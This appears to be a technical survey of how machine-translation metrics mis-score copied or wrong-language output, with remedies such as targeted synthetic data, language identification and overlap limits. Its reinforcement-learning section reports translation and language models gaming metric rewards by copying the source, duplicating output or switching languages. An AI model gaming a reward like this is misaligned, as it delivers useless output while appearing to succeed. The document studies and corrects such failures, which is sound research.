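The most important change for untranslated text is that each input text now has a label in front of it giving its language, along with the country if the language has several major varieties, as in "English (United Kingdom) translation". The labels were meant to help the metric recognize when source text should stay as it is, and to keep it from treating a translation between two dialects as largely untranslated because the texts look so similar.

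The names also give the metric the information it needs to detect wrong-language output, so a developer could now add examples of such output without creating contradictory labels.

However, a metric may not use the language label in its input. In Knowles and colleagues' test, MetricX-25 nearly always preferred English text to a partly Chinese version, although its input should have labelled the English text as Chinese. In ordinary training data the label and the actual language almost always agree, so a model can ignore the label without losing accuracy. Adding training examples with mismatched labels would make comparing the two useful for predicting scores.

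MetricX-25 also removed the upper limit of 25 on its scores, because WMT's texts now often contain several paragraphs and their penalties can add up to more. The synthetic examples, however, kept 25 as their maximum label. Juraska and colleagues point out that most of these examples are single sentences, for which 25 is a reasonable penalty. On long texts, the metric could score an empty or unrelated translation better than a flawed but usable one, since a translation with six major errors has a penalty of 30 while an empty one is labelled 25. To avoid the same problem, any label for copied text would need to increase with the length of the text.

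When scoring without a reference, the new hybrid model had a segment-level accuracy of 54.83% for English–German and 56.66% for Japanese–Chinese on the 2024 MQM data, compared with 52.60% and 53.00% for MetricX-24. System-level results were mixed. The team did not train a version without synthetic data, so the figures do not show how much those examples helped or hurt.

### Teaching COMET to notice wrong numbers and names

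The MetricX examples are mostly gross errors with fixed labels. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tried to train COMET to penalize much smaller errors, and also measured how the retrained metric scored copies.

They found the errors by letting COMET choose translations. Their system generated 100 random translations of each sentence. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding then gives each candidate h its average score when every other translation h′ in turn serves as the reference:

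score(h) = (1/|S|) Σ COMET(source, h, h′)

S is the set of translations used for comparison. The candidate with the highest average score wins. If COMET is insensitive to some kind of error, candidates with that error can win more often than they should, which makes the weakness visible in the output.

In one example, a musician left a band in 1970 in the source but in 1980 in the winning translation. A manual check showed that such errors were common. When chrF++ chose the translations, 4.6% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for a version of COMET trained on DA ratings and 16.6% for one trained on MQM ratings. COMET also chose translations with misspelled or incorrect names more often.

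Amrhein and Sennrich then changed one detail at a time in human translations and measured how far the MBR score fell. For German–English, it fell by 0.024 when they changed a digit in a number and by 0.270, about eleven times as much, when they changed a letter in an ordinary noun. Yet a wrong number is usually more harmful than a typing error in a noun.

To correct this, they retrained COMET with synthetic examples. They took rated German–English and English–German machine translations that contained a number or a name and changed it in one of several ways. The label of the damaged version was the original human rating minus a fixed penalty:

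y(damaged) = y(original) − penalty

The ratings were standardized, so a penalty of 0.8 means 0.8 standard deviations. One advantage of this design over a fixed label is that a mediocre translation with a wrong digit gets a lower label than a good one with the same mistake. The undamaged version of each translation is also in the training data, so only the error can explain why the damaged version has a lower label. The team added about 61,000 damaged translations to 640,000 rated ones and tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

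The table shows how much each change lowered the German–English score before and after retraining.

| Change to the human translation | Original COMET | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit changed | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.152 | 0.305 |
| One digit added | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.243 | 0.435 |
| One letter changed in a noun | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.347 | 0.394 |
| Copy of the source instead | 0.593 | 0.778 | 0.471 | 0.306 |
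| Unrelated sentence instead | 1.277 | 1.081 | 1.076 | 1.225 |

With the largest penalty, COMET became much more sensitive to wrong digits, but its deduction for a copied source fell by about half, to nearly the same as for one changed digit. Adding a digit now lowered the score more than leaving the entire sentence in German. For English–German, the deduction for a copy fell by a smaller proportion, about 41%, from 1.449 to 0.852, and was still far larger than the deduction for a wrong digit.

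A possible explanation is that a copy contains every number and name in the source, nearly always in the correct form. In each synthetic pair, the better version is the one whose numbers and names match the source, so training strengthens the link between such matches and a high score. An unrelated sentence has few matches, and its deduction hardly changed. MT-Ranker carries the same risk, because training on corrupted examples may have taught it to favour words that also appear in the source.

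The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. With the smallest penalty, the deduction for copies rose instead of falling, so the effect is not steady. The original COMET also used model averaging, which the retrained versions did not, and this may explain some of the differences. But the deduction fell between the smallest and the largest penalty in both translation directions, and also when real references replaced the 100 sampled translations. Comparing copies of sentences with and without numbers or names would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the deduction should fall much less for sentences that have neither.

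This change did not show up in the metric's agreement with people. The average system-level correlation with human scores rose by 0.006 with the largest penalty and changed even less with the smaller ones. A developer who checked only that figure would conclude that retraining had improved COMET slightly and done no harm.

Retraining also increased the deductions for some similar errors that were not in the synthetic data. With the largest penalty, the German–English deduction for replacing one name with another rose from 0.122 to 0.267. The deduction for changing a letter in a noun also rose, but the deduction for replacing a whole noun stayed at 0.320. Transfer thus seems to depend on how closely the new error resembles the training examples. For copied text, the deduction fell.

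Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the decoding experiment with the version of COMET that had the largest penalty. The resulting translations had more correct numbers and names than those produced with the original COMET, but chrF++ still did better in three of four comparisons. They suspect that COMET's encoder gives different numbers and rare names very similar vectors, which would be hard to undo with a little extra training.

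Sensitivity to numbers and names, relative to ordinary nouns, was best when the share of synthetic data was about 10%, and raising the share to between 25% and 100% did not improve it. As the share grew, COMET's training data contained fewer undamaged translations to compare with the damaged ones. Agreement with people improved at 10% and 25% but slowly declined at larger shares. The trade-off between robustness and agreement therefore depends on the share of synthetic data, and in this experiment a small share was best for both.

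### Untranslated words in DEMETR

DEMETR, which revealed the weakness in MetricX-23, also tests for single untranslated words. It contains about 31,000 English translations from ten languages, each paired with a version that has one deliberate change. The 35 kinds of change include antonyms, wrong numbers and missing punctuation. Karpinska and colleagues made the untranslated examples by hand. In one, fighter jets are "produkowane by Lockheed Martin", with a Polish word for "manufactured". No test uses a complete copy of the source.

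Nearly every learned metric scored the fully translated version higher. COMET did so for 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 98.3% for COMET-QE and 97.6% for Prism, the two reference-free metrics, and only 73.1% for BLEU.

COMET-QE gives copied sentences high scores but does better on single untranslated words. A Polish word in an English sentence makes the text unusual and may move its vector away from the source's, whereas a complete copy has the same vector as the source. MT-Ranker, by contrast, does better on copies than on single words. Good results on one kind of untranslated text are therefore weak evidence of good results on the other, and a developer should include both in training and test them separately.

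DEMETR's untranslated words are also easier to detect than those in ACES, some of which look like words in the target language. Four of DEMETR's ten source languages (Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese) use a different script from English, so an untranslated word stands out. All of DEMETR's translations are into English, so the results provide no evidence about other target languages.

Ranking a pair correctly does not mean that the size of the deduction is right. Karpinska and colleagues compare each drop in score with the drop for an empty candidate:

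z = [score(good) − score(damaged)] / [score(good) − score(empty)]

For COMET-QE, swapping two neighbouring words had a z of 0.41, but reversing the meaning by adding or removing a negation had a z of only 0.16. COMET-QE also did no better than chance at ranking a translation above an unrelated English sentence. Training on corrupted examples with suitable labels could correct either fault, but labels that only rank the two versions might not correct the first.

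More recent test sets use language models to make such changes. *XQ-MEval* prompts the model to select part of a sentence, add or delete information there, and put the changed part back. Changing a marked part makes it easier to control where the errors are and how many there are. A developer could make training examples the same way, but would then need different material for testing.

### xCOMET, SMAUG and Cometoid

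xCOMET is trained on DEMETR's damaged sentences, among other data. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, combined them with human MQM annotations and with three kinds of artificial hallucination, meaning output that has little or nothing to do with the source:

- a random sentence in place of the translation;
- an unrelated translation whose meaning is as close as possible to the source;
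- a translation in which a sequence of two to four words repeats up to ten times.

None of the hallucinations contains source text, but some DEMETR examples do. If Guerreiro and colleagues used all of DEMETR, about 1,000 of their 176,000 MQM-style examples (0.6%) had one untranslated word. That share is much larger than the 1:5000 that was enough to train MetricX-24 to handle empty translations. xCOMET is therefore a partial exception, since synthetic training data generally contains no untranslated text.

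Training xCOMET on DEMETR does not seem to have helped with the untranslated text in ACES, on which all three versions of xCOMET did worse than the older COMET-22. One reason may be that DEMETR has only English as the target language, while most of the word-level tests in ACES have German. Another may be the order of training. The last phase used about 25,000 high-quality human annotations and more artificial hallucinations, but not DEMETR, and the MetricX-23 experiments show that later training can weaken the effect of earlier synthetic examples. xCOMET also differs from COMET-22 in other ways, so we would need a version trained without DEMETR to tell whether the untranslated words helped a little or not at all.

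Guerreiro and colleagues tested metrics on hallucinations in 3,400 German–English translations, but did not test them on untranslated text. They measured the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen hallucination below a randomly chosen translation of another kind. For output completely unrelated to the source, the largest xCOMET reached 0.964, compared with 0.834 for the largest COMETKiwi. For repetitive output, it reached only 0.844, compared with 0.902 for COMETKiwi and 0.922 for the smaller xCOMET. Training on artificial examples of an error therefore does not guarantee good results on real examples of it.

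For smaller errors, they used SMAUG, a program by Alves and colleagues (2022), to damage good translations in five ways. The table gives the share of damaged Chinese–English translations in which xCOMET found no error.

| Change | Smaller xCOMET | Larger xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Number | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Name | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Added text | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| Mask-filling | 5.0% | 17.0% |

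The mask-filling figures may look worse than they should, because some replacements are harmless. The results for numbers and names clearly improve on those of the COMET models that Amrhein and Sennrich examined. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from the bad translations added to the training data, including DEMETR and the hallucinations. DEMETR contains wrong numbers and replaced names, so the metric would have been trained directly on these errors, and the improvement does not show that training on hallucinations helps a metric detect wrong numbers. xCOMET agreed well with human ratings, but the experiments did not compare it with a version trained without synthetic data, so it is unknown whether adding that data reduced agreement.

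SMAUG's full set of changes works only for English. A sixth operation that put a source word back into the translation would be easy to add, and would test whether xCOMET can find untranslated words outside DEMETR.

Adding more training data of the usual kind does not correct these errors as well as adding targeted examples. Cometoid22 still ranked fewer than half of the untranslated pairs in ACES correctly after its developers had enlarged its training set twice. A few hundred or thousand examples chosen for a particular error raised MetricX-24 from chance level to 94% on empty translations.

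## Selecting and training translators with these metrics, and checks outside the metric

A metric that over-scores copies does little harm when it is used only to grade translations, because few of them are copies. It can do much more harm when it is used to choose the best of many candidate translations, because picking the highest score also selects for the metric's mistakes, and each extra candidate is another chance for a mistake.

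If each candidate is a copy with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one copy among N candidates is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 100, the chance that at least one candidate is a copy is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Selecting with a metric that always scores a copy highest would therefore return a copy for about 63% of the sentences, although 99% of the candidates are translations.

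| Share of copies among candidates | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

A rate of 1 in 2,000 can spoil almost 5% of the output here, whereas in the earlier arithmetic it lowered a metric's agreement with people by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The real share would usually be lower. Copies tend to cluster on certain sentences, and if 1% of the sources produced nothing but copies, only 1% of the output would be affected, however large N was. A copy also has to outscore the best translation among the candidates. It always does under a cosine metric, but COMET-QE scored copies only slightly above human translations on average, so many copies would lose to the best of 99 translations.

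### Searching for a high score

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that selection exposes a basic limitation of reference-free metrics. A translation model scores each possible output y for a source x, and a search procedure looks for the y with the highest score. A reference-free metric M also scores y given only x, so it can serve as a translation model itself:

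best(x) = the y that maximizes M(x, y)

No system can score higher than best(x) on that metric, so anyone who has the metric also has, in principle, the top-scoring system. This doesn't hold for a reference-based metric, because its score also depends on a human translation that the system doesn't have when it translates.

When a metric measures cosine similarity to the source x, the highest-scoring output, best(x), is x itself. Finding it requires no search, and a system that copies every input gets a perfect score.

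Other metrics need a search, but a simple one is enough. For Prism, Deutsch and colleagues ran beam search with the metric's own translation model. One output was "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat", which mistranslates the German "Kater", a word for both a tomcat and a hangover. Prism scored this at −0.4 and the correct human translation at −1.6. For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with a strong WMT 2019 system and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the German–English score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best submission that year. Reference-based metrics often rated the output of such searches as average or worse.

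Deutsch and colleagues also found that scoring a system with a reference-free metric is much like comparing its output with best(x). When they used best(x) in place of references, BERTScore's system scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism's and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. A translation that is better than best(x) therefore loses points for differing from it.

They recommend reference-free metrics for diagnosis, such as flagging translations that may need correction, and advise against using them to measure progress or to declare one system better than another. Where references are missing, they would rather spend money collecting some.

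Agrawal and colleagues looked for signs that Prism ranks systems too high when their output resembles Prism's own, and found none. Deutsch and colleagues later answered that this bias exists even if it did not distort those rankings. The two findings are compatible, because no one had built those systems to score well on Prism.

This kind of search can also be run with reference-based metrics, as Amrhein and Sennrich's decoding experiments with COMET showed. Deutsch and colleagues accept this, but point out that such a search has to work from a guess at the reference, whereas a search with a reference-free metric optimizes exactly the score later used to judge the system. A weakness of their evidence is that they judged the outputs with reference-based metrics rather than having people judge them.

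Reference-free metrics have also improved greatly since 2022. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, lists WMT26 results that average each method's agreement with people on segments and on systems. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 without a reference, while chrF scored 0.746 and COMET 0.736 with one. COMETKiwi scored 0.575, the lowest of the eleven methods listed. These results make it hard to maintain that accurate evaluation requires a reference. But the argument about search still holds, because even a very accurate metric makes mistakes, and a wide enough search will find them.

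### Choosing among candidates

Kanojia and colleagues give a clear recent example of selection going wrong. They needed machine translations to stand in for missing human references at WMT26, and had up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents. Their first selector kept the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identifier then labelled 154 of the chosen translations as the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that it had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145 in the wrong language, or 4.4% of the documents.

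The metrics scored these documents almost the same as correct translations. When Kanojia and colleagues turned off the language check in their final selector, it selected 162 wrong-language documents, and the average MetricX penalty improved by only 0.05 points.

Selection can also favour systems whose developers trained them on the same metric. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) studies such effects, which it calls metric interference. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google used the reference-free mode of MetricX-24 as one of the rewards in training TranslateGemma. Kanojia and colleagues' final selector, which ranks candidates by MetricX-24, chose TranslateGemma's translation for 809 documents, more than any other model's. It chose GPT-5.5's for 764, although GPT-5.5 had supplied up to five candidates per document and TranslateGemma only one.

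TranslateGemma may simply translate well. But where the selector had not kept a candidate from a frontier model, human raters scored the selected texts up to 17 points (out of 100) below the strongest WMT systems, so at least some of the choices with high metric scores were poor.

### Filtering training data

Developers also use metrics to choose the sentence pairs a translation system is trained on. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, tested this with BLEURTQE, a reference-free metric built on mT5. They scored WMT's training data, kept the higher-scoring half, and trained new systems on it. Translation improved in most tests, including by 2.5 COMET points for English–Chinese on the WMT 2023 test set.

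WMT had already cleaned that data. To test the metric on raw web text, the team mixed English–German pairs with an equal number of artificial bad ones and again kept the higher-scoring half. A perfect filter would keep none of the bad pairs, and a random one would keep half of them. They ran the same test on Bicleaner, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence is a translation of the other.

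| Bad pairs | Kept by BLEURTQE | Kept by Bicleaner |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence paired with itself | 47.6% | 0% |
| German sentence paired with itself | 63.8% | 0% |
| Pairs from another language pair | 43.8% | 0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 8.1% | 5.6% |

BLEURTQE does worse than chance on the German copies. Khayrallah and Koehn found that copies equal to 5% of the training data lowered a neural system's score by almost ten BLEU points, so filtering training data with BLEURTQE could leave in enough copies to make a system much worse.

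BLEURTQE did better than Bicleaner on subtle errors. For example, it rejected a pair in which "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" had become flights to Friedrichshafen in German, while Bicleaner kept it. Peter and colleagues therefore recommend removing noise with a conventional filter before applying the metric. But the first filter should not be too strict. When they kept only the pairs that both methods ranked in the better half, about a third of the data remained, and the resulting systems were slightly worse than with BLEURTQE alone.

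### Training on the metric's score

In reinforcement learning, a translation model produces several outputs for a source, a metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If copies of the source score well, the model learns to copy more often, so its later outputs include more copies for training to reinforce.

Copying could spread quickly in this kind of training. Suppose the model generates 8 candidates per sentence and trains only on the best one, any copy among them always scores highest, and after each round the model copies as often as its latest training examples did. A copy rate of 0.01% then grows to 0.08%, 0.6%, 5%, 34% and 96% in five rounds. Real training changes a model more gradually, but the copy rate should follow a similar curve, barely changing at first and then rising suddenly.

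He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, observed this pattern when they, too, trained on the best of 8 candidates, with COMET-QE and similar metrics as the reward. Outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length stayed rare through the early and middle phases of training and could then surge. In one Chinese–English example, the metric scored a correct translation 2.84 and a German one 4.58.

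The worst result was for NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, on Ukrainian paired with English and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while COMET, which also used the references, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. The team read the outputs and found many in the wrong language. They then set the reward to minus infinity whenever a language identifier detected the wrong language or the length was implausible, and BLEURT rose to 65.9.

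The effect was even larger when Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3, a language model that covers about a hundred languages, with MetricX-24 as the only reward. The share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. For translation from their seven test languages, spBLEU (a multilingual version of BLEU) fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

Liu and colleagues also report that models trained this way can end up repeating the source, which the metric gives a perfect score. A much smaller model instead learned to write every translation twice. They think MetricX treated the second version as a reference that matched the first. Both results are consistent with the earlier concern that MetricX-24's training data may teach it to give identical texts a perfect score.

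Their own reward has three parts:

- r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language
- r = q + 20 · F1 otherwise

Here q is the MetricX score, which ranges from −25 to 0, and F1 measures how completely a word aligner can match the words of the source and the output. F1 falls when the output omits or adds something.

Word alignment has the same weakness as other embedding methods, because a copied word matches itself perfectly. Since GlotLID can miss a few copied words, mixing languages could have raised the model's reward. Liu and colleagues therefore use MaskLID, a tool for mixed-language text, to remove the foreign segments before alignment.

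Without MaskLID, the aligner would match all six words in "The cat is on the tapis", for an F1 of 1. If MaskLID removes "tapis", the remaining five words match five of the six source words, F1 falls to 0.91, and the reward falls by 1.8 points. In a 30-word sentence, one untranslated word would lower the reward by only 0.3 points.

With the full reward, 4.44% of the output was in the wrong language and spBLEU rose to 18.11. With the language check but no word alignment, slightly less was in the wrong language (3.96%), but the outputs were too long and spBLEU was only 12.38. xCOMET scored these overlong translations slightly higher, so a second neural metric would not have revealed the problem. Human judges confirmed that the full method helped. For English–Kannada, they preferred the retrained model's translation in 51% of cases and found the two equally good in 39%.

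Two other papers describe partial copying when the reward measures similarity of meaning. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model raised its reward by writing vague paraphrases or copying source tokens. The remedy was a reward that compares the output with a reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the output often mixed Tibetan and Chinese when the reward was embedding similarity with no check on the output's language. Adding that check removed the incentive to mix languages and gave the best similarity scores.

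Studies have documented copying under such rewards, but no one seems to have counted it separately from other wrong-language output. He, Wang and colleagues include copies in their wrong-language figures, and Liu and colleagues report only an overall rate of wrong-language output.

Training on these metrics does not always lead to copying. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB-200 on the average of COMETKiwi's score and the cosine similarity from LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. An exact copy of the source gets the maximum LaBSE similarity. Yet translation from English improved for all 13 target languages, by up to 5.03 points on chrF++, a variant of chrF. Widespread copying would have lowered chrF++ sharply, because it compares the output with a reference translation.

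One likely reason is that they froze the original model's weights and trained only a small set of added ones, for about 3,000 steps. The model could therefore drift less than in He, Wang and colleagues' experiments with NLLB-200. COMETKiwi also did well on whole copies in ACES, so it may have counteracted LaBSE.

In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the Tibetan model's chrF++ score dropped below 2 unless the team stopped training early. They attribute this to how the method compares candidates, which is to subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. When all the candidates score almost the same, tiny differences therefore lead to large changes in the model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues call the resulting output degenerate but do not say whether it contained copies.

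### Language identification and overlap limits

Most of these remedies add a separate program that checks something the metric ignores. These checks are also useful for human translations. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) checked professional translators' drafts with a language identifier and a test for copied source text before anyone reviewed them.

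A language identifier catches most wrong-language output, and also whole copies, because a copied French sentence is not in English. Kanojia and colleagues built one into their final selector with this formula:

F = z − 3p

For each candidate, z is the number of standard deviations by which its MetricX score is better than the average for that document, and p is the identifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, if it reports the wrong language, or 0 otherwise. A Russian candidate with a z of 1.5 and a p of 0.95 drops to −1.35, so a Kazakh candidate with a z of 1.3 wins. After this change, the identifier found no selected documents in the wrong language. Having GPT-5.5 correct the selected texts worked almost as well, but it rewrote more than 98% of them when fewer than 5% had the problem.

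The main drawback is that the language identifier makes mistakes. It often mistook Indonesian for Malay, so the penalty lowered the scores of good Indonesian translations. Kanojia and colleagues also warn that identifiers may confuse Japanese and Chinese in texts with many shared characters, and He, Wang and colleagues consider identifiers unreliable for languages with very little data. Very short texts are a problem in any language, since a button labelled "Menu" could be French or English. A single untranslated word also rarely changes the language identified for a whole sentence.

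Where such mistakes are common, a penalty in proportion to the identifier's confidence is safer than outright rejection. If the identifier mislabels every candidate with similar confidence, the penalty leaves their order almost unchanged, whereas rejection would leave nothing to choose from. He, Wang and colleagues could use a penalty of minus infinity because their training method only picks a winner, but a method that averages the rewards needs a finite penalty, such as Liu and colleagues' −25.

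An overlap limit rejects a candidate if it shares too many words with the source. It catches whole copies without identifying any language, so it also works when Catalan text is left unchanged instead of being translated into Spanish. But it misses the Italian translation of the French cat sentence, which shares no words with the source, and it is too coarse to catch a single untranslated word.

Names and titles can cause false alarms, as with Ott and colleagues' counting rule, so the limit needs an exemption for them, like the one in *XQ-MEval*. Related languages also share ordinary words, so each language pair needs its own limit. A developer could measure the overlap in a large set of human translations and set the limit just above the overlap found in nearly all of them.

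### A second metric, or several

When a test set has references, a reference-based metric is a useful second check during development. It doesn't need a neural network, as chrF's results on the untranslated pairs in ACES showed. Having a reference is not enough by itself, since COMET uses one and its scores still rose during He, Wang and colleagues' failed training run. COMET is especially lenient when the wrong language resembles the right one.

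BLEURT exposed that failure, but it also has weaknesses. Jon and Bojar (2024), in *GAATME*, repeatedly recombined Czech–English translations and changed words in them, keeping the versions that a chosen metric scored highest. With BLEURT as the target, 78% of the results they checked scored higher than the original translation but contained a serious new error, compared with 26% for COMET-22. Many of the versions that BLEURT scored highly contained rare or foreign words. BLEURT is therefore risky to use as a training reward, but reasonable as a check on a model trained with another metric.

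When no reference exists, the other candidates can take its place. Kanojia and colleagues tried this by using COMET to compare each of the top three candidates for a document with the other two. The number of documents flagged as being in the wrong language fell only from 154 to 87. If two of the three candidates for a Kazakh text are in Russian, they resemble each other, so the Kazakh candidate isn't chosen.

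Combining several metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. Kanojia and colleagues' first selector combined two metrics, and both over-scored fluent text in the wrong language. Jon and Bojar point out that neural metrics share much of their design and training data, so they probably also miss the same errors. It is better to combine a trained metric with a different kind of method, such as word alignment with masking or a language model whose prompt names the target language. *Hy-MT3*'s judge, for example, receives the translation instruction along with the source and the candidate.

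How the scores are combined also matters. Suppose three metrics give a copy 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, and a good translation 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80. The copy has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.78, but the translation wins if each is judged by its lowest score. However, using the lowest score means that an error by one metric can cause a good translation to be rejected.

### A simple procedure

The following steps combine the cheaper checks. The thresholds are only starting points.

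1. Set aside names, titles, numbers and web addresses that appear in both the source and the candidate.
2. Reject the candidate as a copy if more than half of its remaining words occur in the source.
3. If at least five words remain, run a language identifier on them. Reject the candidate if the result is clearly another language, but only lower its score if the identifier often confuses the two languages.
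4. Look up any remaining word that also occurs in the source in a list of common words of the target language. If it is missing, mark the candidate as partly untranslated and use it only when there is no unmarked one.
5. Let the metric rank what is left. If nothing is left, translate again or ask a person.

Here are the results for four outputs where the user asked for English. The source is "Le chat est sur le tapis" for the first three and "Édith Piaf chante La Vie en rose" for the last.

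| Output | Remaining words found in the source | Language | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Le chat est sur le tapis" | 6 of 6 | not checked | reject as a copy |
| "Il gatto è sul tappeto" | 0 of 5 | Italian | reject as wrong language |
| "The cat is on the tapis" | 1 of 6 | English | mark "tapis" as untranslated |
| "Édith Piaf sings La Vie en rose" | 0 of 1 | too short to check | accept |

The last decision depends on recognizing "La Vie en rose" as a title. If the program sets aside only the singer's name, four of the remaining five words occur in the source, so it rejects a correct translation.

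The third depends on the word list, which should contain only common words. Large English dictionaries include "tapis", from the old phrase "on the tapis" (under discussion). Jon and Bojar were similarly surprised to find foreign words in their English word list.

Adapted words can still pass the first four steps. For example, the faulty German translation "Amateur-Doubling-Schauspielern" from ACES would pass because "Doubling" is not a word in the French source and would not change the language label. The metric would then have to rank a better translation higher, and reference-free metrics are often unreliable on such words.
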